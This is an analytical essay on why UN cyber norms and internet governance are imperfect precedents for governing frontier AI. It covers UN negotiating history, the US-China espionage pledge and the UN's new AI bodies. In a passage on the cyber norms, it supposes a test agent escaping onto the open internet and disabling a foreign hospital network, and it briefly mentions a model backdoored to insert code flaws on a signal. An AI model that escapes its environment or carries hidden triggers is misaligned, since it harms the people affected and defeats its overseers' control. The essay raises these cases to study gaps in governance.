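# Where cyber and internet governance precedents fail for frontier AI

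## What is being compared: cyber norms, internet coordination and frontier AI

Governments, companies and researchers are trying to work out what rules the most capable AI systems need and who should make them. Most look for an older technology that raised similar problems. They often borrow from the United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace and from the technical organisations that keep the internet working as one network.

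The UN talks and the technical organisations are both usually called "cyber and internet governance", but they have little in common. The UN talks are diplomacy about what hostile acts one government may carry out against another through computers. Only governments make the decisions, and many of them distrust each other. The technical organisations deal with compatibility. Engineers and companies do most of the work, and nearly everyone who takes part shares the goal of getting messages delivered. A lesson from one may not apply to the other, let alone to AI.

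### Diplomacy between states

Cyber security reached the UN in 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and security, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. (ICT, or information and communications technology, is the UN's usual term for cyber.) From 2004 the Assembly set up six Groups of Governmental Experts, or GGEs, small groups of states that studied the problem and issued a report if every member agreed to it. The first had 15 members, according to a fact sheet from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office; the last, which finished in 2021, had 25, including the United States, Russia and China. Four of the six produced an agreed report, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026).

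The Open-Ended Working Group, or OEWG, opened discussion of the same subject to all UN member states. Two of these groups ran in succession between 2019 and 2025, and both ended in consensus. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 statements by states over the second group's 11 sessions. Under the consensus rule, any state could keep a sentence out of the final text, so the agreed reports contain much less than the states discussed. Together, the two formats produced a set of voluntary cyber norms, an affirmation that international law applies to cyberspace, and confidence-building measures, such as a directory of contact points, to lower the risk of states misreading one another.

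The Global Mechanism, the permanent successor to the OEWG, held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. States will meet in plenary every year and review the arrangement every five years. Two smaller thematic groups will also meet, one on specific security problems and the other on helping states build their cyber capacity. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the Mechanism kept the OEWG's consensus rule, which gives every state a veto. Companies and researchers can attend and sometimes speak, but negotiation and decisions remain "exclusive prerogatives of Member States", in UNODA's wording. Any state can keep an organisation out of the plenary by objecting, without giving a reason. In the first round of applications, states blocked 50 of 92 organisations.

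### Coordination among engineers

The internet consists of many separately owned networks that can exchange traffic only if they follow the same technical conventions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body, writes the core conventions. Its participants circulate, criticise and revise proposals in documents called Requests for Comments. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, traces this practice to the academic custom of sharing ideas freely, and contrasts it with the more closed and formal procedures of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency.

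Internet addresses also have to be unique, because traffic meant for one organisation could otherwise end up with another. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates domain names and the top-level allocation of the numerical addresses behind them. The IETF and ICANN are both technical stewards, which means others follow their decisions because the technology needs coordination. The UN-convened Internet Governance Forum is a place for discussion and has no power to make decisions.

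### Frontier AI and the two UN bodies for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A model stops counting as frontier AI as better ones appear. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI gives agents a central place and, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, describes them as working with "diminishing human oversight".

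Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer's knowledge. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and restrict or withdraw the model. Developers can't do this with copies on other people's computers. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

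The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, under the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one summary report a year. The Assembly requires that report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The central warning of the first report, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the summary on the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

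The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments talk with companies, researchers and civil society. The co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The second is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet decided whether there will be a third.

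The Global Dialogue and the cyber talks have very different mandates, although one of the Dialogue's 2026 co-chairs also chairs the Global Mechanism. The Assembly confined the Dialogue and the Panel to non-military matters, whereas the cyber talks are entirely about international security. The co-chairs of the Dialogue's second meeting will hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the Dialogue comes to negotiation.

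### How an argument from precedent works

The argument that AI needs inspectors because inspectors kept nuclear weapons rare leaves out a premise. Inspectors helped keep nuclear weapons rare because a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can find and count, so the argument assumes that AI depends on something equally scarce and countable. If it doesn't, the nuclear history gives no reason to expect that inspecting AI would work.

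The same goes for failures. An arrangement that failed because some condition was missing may work well where that condition holds. Citing a failure in cyber governance is therefore no better an argument than citing a success with nuclear weapons until someone explains why the cyber arrangement failed.

People often compare AI with something else without noticing. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, observes that proposals to model an AI agency on an existing organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the physics laboratory CERN, tend to imply a comparison between AI and whatever that organisation handles. The comparison then shapes opinions on which AI problems need a global body and whether such a body is feasible.

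A single precedent is weak evidence because there are few cases and they differ in many ways. It is hard to identify the condition that mattered, even by comparing two similar cases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements, including the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The chemical treaty has an organisation with inspectors. The biological treaty relies on states to report on themselves, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. The paper concludes that verification is essential, which is probably right. But Syria used chemical weapons despite the inspectors, and the two treaties differ in more than inspection, since a laboratory that studies a disease can look much like one that makes a weapon of it.

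### RAND's four analogues

The most useful worked example is Vermeer's study for the American research organisation RAND. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them. For instance, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the IAEA. The table shows the four features Vermeer compared, and its last row gives the kind of AI for which he thinks each model might work.

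| Feature | Nuclear | The internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to people or to national security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to enter | Yes | Less so as time passed | No | No |
| Hardware or materials that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Might suit AI that is | dangerous, costly and dependent on trackable hardware | of minimal risk | none; a warning | dangerous but easy to obtain |

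Some entries apply only to a particular period. The "no" for internet risks describes the early network, before anyone connected power stations to it, and the genetic engineering column describes the field in 1975.

Nuclear controls worked better than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it. In Vermeer's account, the controls that lasted were on physical things: fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Secrecy mattered less, because secrets leak and a determined state can redo the research. The end products of AI development are model weights and code, so he argues that the nuclear model has limited use unless AI has some physical input that governments can monitor as they do uranium.

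The US government paid for the early research on the internet, was an important first customer, and then left the design to engineers. It privatised the main research network in 1995. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case on record of private-sector leadership in governing a technology, although it had a drawback for governments, since the IETF later turned down a US request to change its protocols to allow lawful access to communications. But the internet's builders shared a culture of openness, and nobody at the time saw the network as a danger to life or national security, whereas people have had such fears about AI from its beginnings. Vermeer writes that anyone who wants to govern AI as engineers governed the internet has to explain how that would restrain competitors and adversaries who do not share the engineers' norms.

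His cautionary example is strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition and restricted from export for about two decades. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the deliberately weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023, in a radio standard for public safety agencies. He concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

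Restraint by scientists has both succeeded and failed in genetic engineering. In the early 1970s scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and everyone complied. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments under restrictions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in violation of his country's regulations. Colleagues who knew of the work had not stopped him. Vermeer's explanation is that in 1975 a small field was discussing technical safety, whereas by 2018 there were many more parties, more money and a dispute about ethics. He expects a moratorium on AI research to fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that even many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it.

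The method is sound, but the sorting is less stable than the table suggests. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and specialised hardware, which puts the model in the nuclear column. If the developer then publishes the weights, others can get it for little more than the cost of running it, and it moves that same day to the column for things that are dangerous and easy to obtain.

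There is also a gap in the coverage. The internet case in the RAND study is about technical coordination. Diplomacy over state conduct in cyberspace is not among the four, and features that matter a great deal there, such as whether a victim can tell who attacked, have no row in the table. A test of the cyber and internet precedents therefore needs a longer list of conditions:

- Who must the rules bind? Cyber norms address states, and technical standards address whoever builds or runs a network.
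- How fast can the rule-makers work, compared with the technology?
- Who holds the decisive capability, and so is able to keep or break a promise about it?
- Can investigators trace a harm to whoever caused it?
- Does a technical body exist whose decisions others accept, and what makes them accept it?
- What catastrophe is at stake, and how good is the evidence that it could happen?

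## What the UN cyber norms ask of states, and what came of them

All eleven UN cyber norms concern what states should or should not do. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on them in June 2015, and the General Assembly then called on every member state to be guided by them. Later groups explained the norms at greater length but added none. The table takes the norms from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) and sorts them by type.

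| Type | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not damage or disable critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly support such an attack |
| Emergency responders | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own for attacks |
| Territory | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| Cooperation | Work with others on stability; weigh all the evidence after an incident; share information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals; answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
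| Protection at home | Protect its own critical infrastructure; respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| Supply chains | Take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy; try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| Vulnerabilities | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies |

Emergency response teams are specialists who contain cyberattacks and restore systems. Critical infrastructure means services such as power, water and hospitals, and each state decides for itself what counts. The restraint norm applies only to intentional damage that also breaches international law.

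### How the norms work

States can enforce the norms only by objecting publicly when another state breaks them. Because states agree on the norms in advance, they can object in terms the offender has already accepted. The experts wrote that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States", but that they do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits.

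Some governments do use the norms this way. France cited breaches of them in its first public attribution of a cyberattack, and Czechia has done the same, according to *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Nobody inspects whether states follow the norms, and a state that breaks one faces no set penalty. In RUSI's *UN Norms*, James Lewis, who advised the 2015 group, calls the lack of accountability the chief problem. He thinks an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. The chair of the second OEWG proposed something milder, a voluntary checklist with items as undemanding as acknowledging receipt of a message. States left it out of their final report as part of a compromise over whether to develop new norms, and passed the draft on to the Global Mechanism.

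### What the negotiators left out

Lewis observes that if the main problems of cyber security are crime, espionage and warfare, the UN groups addressed none of them. A different UN office handled crime, and states have since agreed on a binding convention on it. UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage. The groups discussed offensive operations only in general terms and set aside privacy and data protection as outside international security.

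The major cyber powers wanted it this way. None of them would give up offensive operations or discuss spying, which is hard to separate from cyber warfare. Russia and China argued that naming the laws of armed conflict in the text would legitimise war in cyberspace, which they said should be a "zone of peace". Lewis finds that argument absurd coming from those two governments, but adds that some Western powers were content with the impasse because it left them free to act. The 2015 report does list four principles from the laws of war (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) in its section on international law, but it doesn't mention where they come from.

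Lewis thinks these exclusions made agreement possible, and later events give this view some support. The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, and *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025) identifies the right of self-defence as the most contentious issue. But Russian interference in the 2016 American election had already damaged relations, so the topic may not have been decisive.

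The UN similarly limited the Global Dialogue on AI to non-military matters. This exclusion may matter less for AI than it did for cyber, where the excluded topics were most of the danger. A civilian mandate for AI still covers a company that trains a dangerous model for ordinary commercial reasons, though not what armies and intelligence agencies do with the model afterwards.

### What states did afterwards

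States have a poor record of following the outright prohibitions. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, writes that the norms against attacking infrastructure, harming response teams and tolerating attacks from one's own territory can appear "so routinely flouted" that they undermine confidence in the whole process. Cybercrime has grown, and Russia's reputation seems to have suffered little from harbouring criminals. Devanny also judges that pre-positioning, or hiding malware in another country's infrastructure for later use, was a worse problem in 2025 than in 2015.

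Pre-positioning led to an open quarrel at the UN in February 2025. The American delegate condemned China for doing it widely in the United States and elsewhere to cause panic and deter American action. China's delegate replied by asking the United States to declare that it had never done the same to anyone. The text of the restraint norm does not settle whether pre-positioning violates it, since unused malware has not yet damaged or impaired anything. Lewis proposes a new norm against pre-positioning in peacetime, which suggests he thinks the present wording is inadequate.

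Devanny's verdict is a general judgement rather than a count of attacks, and nobody can know how states would have behaved without the norms. Still, even the norms' defenders in the RUSI collection don't claim that attacks have fallen. They argue mainly that the norms give governments a common language. One reason states don't act as they promised may be that diplomats negotiate the norms while military and intelligence agencies run the operations. Devanny suspects that the norms reflect what diplomats say is acceptable more than what their governments believe.

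### The US-China pledge on commercial spying

The US-China cybersecurity agreement, made outside the UN, was a more specific promise and allows a better test. The United States accepts that governments spy on each other for national security, but objects when a government steals trade secrets to help its companies. It did not propose that distinction as a norm to the 2015 UN group, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). Instead, it pressured China directly. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and by August 2015 the government was reportedly preparing sanctions.

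Presidents Obama and Xi announced a deal the next month. Both governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). They also agreed to help, on request, to investigate or stop malicious activity coming from their territory, to set up a hotline, and to hold ministerial talks twice a year. Two months later the G20 leaders adopted almost the same wording on theft. Burke, in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), doubts that they would have done so without the bilateral deal.

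Breaches by 72 groups that the security company FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests fell by 90 percent in two years, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army and campaign against corruption, public exposure of the hackers, and the American indictments and threats of sanctions. Thirteen of the groups went on breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. The pledge therefore looks more like a public commitment to a change already under way than the cause of it, though it may have helped the change last.

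Accounts of when the agreement broke down conflict. Lewis wrote in 2026 that it collapsed after a few months, but in July 2018 he had said that "most people think it's holding", as Inside Cybersecurity's *CSIS' Lewis* reported. An American counterintelligence report from the same month found that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before the pledge, according to Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*. By November 2018 the US Trade Representative was accusing China of more frequent and more sophisticated theft since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The evidence from the time fits a serious breakdown in 2018 better than one within months of the summit.

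There are several explanations of why it failed:

- China never meant to keep it. Burke reports the view that Xi signed because the pledge suited his plans to clean up the army and make Chinese hacking quieter. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* likewise judges that China's early compliance was probably a coincidence of internal changes.
- Xi may have seen it as a personal promise to Obama, which lapsed when Donald Trump took office.
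- The trade war gave China a financial reason to resume. Ross Rustici of the security firm Cybereason made this argument in C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018).
- The two sides never defined the line between commercial and security spying. Lewis says that China counted stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industrial base as national security.

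The last explanation accounts for the most, because it shows how each side could think it was in the right. China officially counts economic security as part of national security. In 2012 a state oil company asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas firms to strengthen its position in negotiations, according to the first part of The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*. The second part finds fairly little evidence of blatant breaches of the pledge's exact terms, and suggests that the word "knowingly" encouraged China to make its role easier to deny. The trade war better explains the timing.

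Even a broken pledge had some use. When Britain accused a hacking group of working for China's Ministry of State Security, it could point to the G20 commitment and to a parallel promise China had made to Britain in 2015, according to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*.

A similar pledge about frontier AI would face a problem of definition, because the weights of a leading model are both a company's most valuable trade secret and of interest to a foreign army. A government that stole them could truthfully say it did so for national security.

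### The norms applied to frontier AI

A government that uses an AI agent to disable another country's power grid breaks the restraint norm, just as it would if its officers had typed the commands. Lewis points out that the 2015 norms do not address AI, but this omission matters little for deliberate attacks by states.

The restraint norm does not cover cases where nobody is attacking. Suppose a company is testing an agent on its own computers, and the agent gets onto the open internet and knocks out a hospital network abroad while trying to finish its task. No state did this and nobody intended the damage, so the norm does not apply. Nor does it apply to a company that trains a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, because there is no act to judge until someone uses the model.

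The cooperation norms carry over better. A country under attack from an AI agent could ask the state where the agent is running for help, and that state could order a company to shut it off. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which explains the norms in more detail, provides that a state should offer whatever help is reasonably available but need not guarantee a result. If someone is running the agent privately on an open-weight model, the authorities would first have to find the hardware. The norm about weighing all the evidence would also become more important, because a government that traced an intrusion to a foreign ministry's agent would still need to learn whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

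The norm on emergency responders is a bargain in which other states leave a country's teams alone and its government does not use them for attacks. The closest equivalent in AI would be public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. The second half of the bargain is the useful part here, because a developer or a foreign government will hesitate to open a model to examiners who might pass what they learn to an intelligence agency. A promise not to use the examiners for spying would address that fear, though it would be hard to check.

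The supply-chain norm comes closest to regulating a product before it hurts anyone. In 2021 the experts suggested that governments require vendors to build in safety and security from the design stage onwards, and consider independent certification. A government could ask the same of an AI developer. The norm's warning about hidden functions would also cover a model that someone had secretly trained to insert flaws into code on a signal, but it fits poorly when dangerous behaviour emerged in training without anyone putting it there. The part about spreading malicious tools is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can find software flaws for attackers as well as for the people repairing them.

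Reporting vulnerabilities works in ordinary software because the maker can write and distribute a fix. The developer of a closed model can often do something similar, although blocking one way around a safeguard may leave others open. Nobody can force a fix onto open-weight copies, so publishing a weakness in them may help attackers for as long as people use the model.

The norm that states should protect their own infrastructure transfers most easily to frontier AI. Tested backups help a hospital recover whether a foreign army, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent caused the failure, and states can follow the norm without determining which.

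### Harm from a state's own territory

The territorial norm looks like the best candidate for AI because it concerns what a state allows others to do within its borders. Lawyers call this kind of duty due diligence, meaning that the state should take reasonable care to prevent harm but does not guarantee that none will occur.

Suppose a company in country A runs a model on domestic servers, and an agent built on that model breaks into country B's payment system and disables it. Under the 2021 explanation, B should notify A. A should acknowledge the notice, which does not mean accepting B's account, and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether anyone has committed a wrongful act. A should also take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end the activity. In practice, A's government would tell the company to switch the agent off. The norm is voluntary, but B could cite the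 agreed text if A did nothing.

However, the duty arises only once A knows of the activity or receives a notification in good faith, and the experts added that nobody expects states to monitor everything that happens on networks in their territory. A therefore has no duty under this norm to test models before release, license developers or ask what they are building. If anything, A is better off not looking, because what it finds could trigger the duty.

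A could also argue that the norm never applied. An internationally wrongful act is, strictly, a state's breach of its obligations under international law. The 2021 explanation extends the norm to private groups that use a state's territory for such acts, but an agent's mistake during an ordinary commercial job hardly fits that description.

Geography is a further problem, because AI companies rent computers in many countries and open-weight models can run anywhere. Even if A accepts that accidents count, its duty depends on where the model is running:

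| Situation | Duty of the developer's home state under the norm |
|---|---|
| The model runs on servers at home and damages a network abroad | Take reasonable steps to stop it, once aware |
| The model runs on servers in another country | Little or none; the duty falls mainly on the country with the servers |
| Someone abroad downloads an open-weight model and causes damage with it | None |
| The company trains or tests a dangerous model at home, and nothing has gone wrong yet | None |

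To cover the last three cases, states would have to rewrite the norm. The duty would fall on whichever state has authority over the developer. Serious damage, or a clear risk of it, would be enough to trigger the duty. The state would also have to find out what its companies were building instead of waiting for a complaint. That last change conflicts with what 25 states agreed about monitoring in 2021, although monitoring a few frontier developers is a far smaller job than monitoring every network in a country.

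Agreement would be hard to reach at the UN. Proposals for new cyber norms, including one on AI, divided the OEWG. According to the RUSI collection, many states that favour new norms also want a binding cyber treaty. Marconi and Greco write that Russia and China favour binding rules, while the United States and the EU prefer existing law and voluntary norms.

The 2015 US-China deal offers a smaller step that needs only two governments. The two sides promised to help each other deal with malicious activity from their territory and to report back on their investigations. They also agreed to use the twice-yearly talks to review how quickly and how well each had answered the other's requests. An AI version could cover accidents as well as attacks, but it would still start with a complaint, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model that had not yet caused harm.

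## UN consensus and the speed of AI development

Extending the territorial norm to AI developers would mean going back through the UN process that produced it, which took 17 years, from the first UN resolution on cyber security in 1998 to the list of norms in 2015. Whether the UN is too slow for AI depends on why that process took so long and on what kind of rule states want to write.

### How states make a consensus text

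Each of the temporary cyber groups began with a resolution, proposed by a state and adopted by the General Assembly, that fixed the group's subject, membership and end date. The subject was hard to change afterwards. ChatGPT launched during the OEWG's second term, which ran from 2021 to 2025, but the group had no mandate to address AI, as EU Cyber Direct points out. Delegates did bring up AI when they discussed threats, though they had not been asked to write rules for it. Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* mentions their concerns about the data used in machine learning and about more sophisticated attacks.

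States also disagreed about membership. After the fifth GGE failed in 2017, the United States wanted another small expert group, while Russia wanted one open to every member state, according to *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, a Freeman Spogli Institute article by a former South Korean delegate. The General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, approved both in 2018. The two groups then worked on largely the same issues until 2021.

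Inside a group, the chair listens to statements, circulates a draft and revises it until nobody objects. The second OEWG also met informally between its sessions and agreed on a progress report every year from 2022 to 2024. The South Korean delegate, who attended in 2021 and 2022, recalls that even these administrative reports were difficult to agree on. Many delegates cared more about opposing their rivals' proposals than about finding common ground.

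The consensus rule gives a few objecting states leverage over the majority. Suppose 190 states want a sentence about AI and three do not. The chair can drop the sentence, make it vague enough for the three to accept, or offer them something they want elsewhere in the text. The three can wait, because the old text stands if the talks produce nothing. Their position weakens only near the deadline, when one more objection could block the whole report, including the parts they like. EU Cyber Direct credits this deadline pressure with producing the OEWG's agreed texts.

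Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft complains in the Digital Watch collection that the consensus rule lets a small number of states block progress. The rule also protects existing agreements, because a government that wants to delete a norm needs every other state's consent. Eugene Tan, a researcher in Singapore, writes in the same collection that most states resisted attempts to roll back earlier commitments and that much of the existing framework survived.

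Finally, states spent time on renewal. Every temporary group had an end date, so they had to negotiate what would follow it while still negotiating about cyber security.

### Where the years went

| Date | Event | Years since the first resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Russia introduces the first resolution | 0 |
| 2005 | The first GGE ends without a report | 7 |
| 2010 | The second GGE agrees a report | 12 |
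| 2013 | The third GGE agrees that international law applies to cyberspace | 15 |
| 2015 | The fourth GGE agrees the eleven norms | 17 |
| 2017 | The fifth GGE fails | 19 |
| 2019 | The sixth GGE and the first OEWG start work side by side | 21 |
| 2021 | Both agree reports, and the second OEWG begins | 23 |
| July 2025 | The second OEWG agrees its final report, which provides for a permanent body | 27 |
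| July 2026 | The Global Mechanism holds its first substantive session | 28 |

Much of the delay came before and between the expert groups' discussions. Six years passed before the first group met, and the first agreed report came five years after that group failed. The Freeman Spogli article describes the groups' discussions as "year-long", so experts with a mandate and some goodwill could write a text fairly quickly.

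The same article blames the slowdown on worsening relations between the United States and its rivals, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That explains part of the slowdown, but states agreed on the eleven norms a year after Russia seized Crimea, and the OEWG produced an agreed report every year from 2022 to 2025. It did so by asking less of states, seeking practical steps such as the contact directory rather than new norms.

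The Global Mechanism removes the need for renewal, because the review at the end of each five-year cycle can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. The General Assembly established it by resolution in November 2025, according to a Fudan University page.

The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, but a state can raise a new technology at any yearly plenary. However, the Mechanism no longer has the deadline that used to force agreement. Delegates disagreed over who appoints the thematic groups' leaders, both at the organisational session in March 2026 and at the July session. They did agree on agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries. The thematic groups are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct expects the first cycle to produce practical results, such as turning the contact directory into a working crisis tool, and advises against judging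 the cycle by whether it produces a treaty.

### The first Global Dialogue on AI

The UN set up its AI bodies much faster. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, trace the idea to a 2021 report by the Secretary-General that called for stronger governance of new technologies. He convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. In 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and member states endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly's resolution followed in August 2025. The Dialogue first met less than three years after the advisory body did.

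One reason for the speed is that states had little to dispute about the Dialogue, which does not negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Scientific Panel was even quicker because its members do not take instructions from governments. They finished their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Even so, the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, called the report its authors' "minimum consensus", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

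Most of the Geneva session consisted of statements and panel discussions. The organisers had to close the ministers' segment before every state on the list had spoken. Two months later the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI promises a great deal for development, provided countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity.
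- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could sign these. None contains a test, a threshold or a date. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) calls the meeting a significant milestone but says it avoided the subjects most likely to divide the participants, including military uses, mass surveillance and corporate power.

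The consultations before the meeting revealed a disagreement that will continue after it. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". This is a reasonable order of priorities for a country with little computing power and few AI specialists, but it also means that rules for frontier models compete for time with capacity-building, which more governments care about.

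Tammsaar asked participants to bring specific commitments, instead of restated principles, to the second Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027. The obstacle, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

### The United States and China in Geneva

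The United States had opposed the project from the start. It spoke against it at the Security Council the day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025 (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The position had softened slightly by June, when a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The United States then took part in Geneva at working level, sending a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

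China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, who offered to help other countries develop AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (2026). Its ambassador in Geneva called for the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI. He also defended each country's right to choose AI products without taking sides, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

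China was clearly the more welcoming of the two, but supporting a forum that can't bind anyone commits a country to very little. Komaitis found both countries reluctant to make collective commitments. A proposal to limit what Chinese developers could release would have been a better test of China's support, but nobody made one in Geneva.

### Five years on the two calendars

The Scientific Panel's report supplies a rate of change to set beside the UN's timetable. Tanner and colleagues report its finding that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months. Researchers usually measure this capacity by how long the same task takes a skilled person. Take an agent that can handle a one-hour task at the start. If the trend held, its successors would manage tasks of these lengths:

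| Time elapsed | If capacity doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, from one plenary to the next | about 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 60 months, a full cycle of the Global Mechanism | about 380 hours | about 33,000 hours |

The lower figure for five years is more than nine weeks of full-time work, and the higher one is about 16 years. Neither is a forecast, since the trend could slow down and it is not obvious what a 16-year software task would be. But both rates fall within the Panel's range, and after five years they give figures that differ by a factor of 86. A diplomat who writes a number into a text today therefore can't know whether it will still separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones at the end of the cycle.

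Exam scores are a second measure, and they track change that has already happened. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced an exam of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

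The two scores are not strictly comparable. The 2026 model had tools, which typically means web search and the ability to run code, and the 2025 models did not. The exam's makers also removed questions that the leading models of the day could answer, which lowered the first scores. The rise of 66 points therefore overstates how much the underlying models improved. The score with tools is still more relevant to rules about misuse, because people who want to do harm with a model will give it whatever tools are available.

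The rise took 22 months, about as long as states took to go from agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, to holding its first session.

### Which rules go out of date

Speed matters much less for general principles. When the third GGE agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, nobody was using AI agents to break into networks, yet the principle covers a government that does so now. The ban on damaging another country's infrastructure has lasted equally well. A principle about AI, such as a duty on states to know what their most advanced developers are building, could probably still apply after ten years of progress too.

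Principles of this kind last partly because they settle little. More than a decade after states agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, they are still explaining what they think it requires. More than 30 countries submitted formal positions to the second OEWG, according to Malisevic. Broad wording can also cover people it was not meant to cover. The Freeman Spogli article cites the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that critics say criminalizes innocent activities and discourages research.

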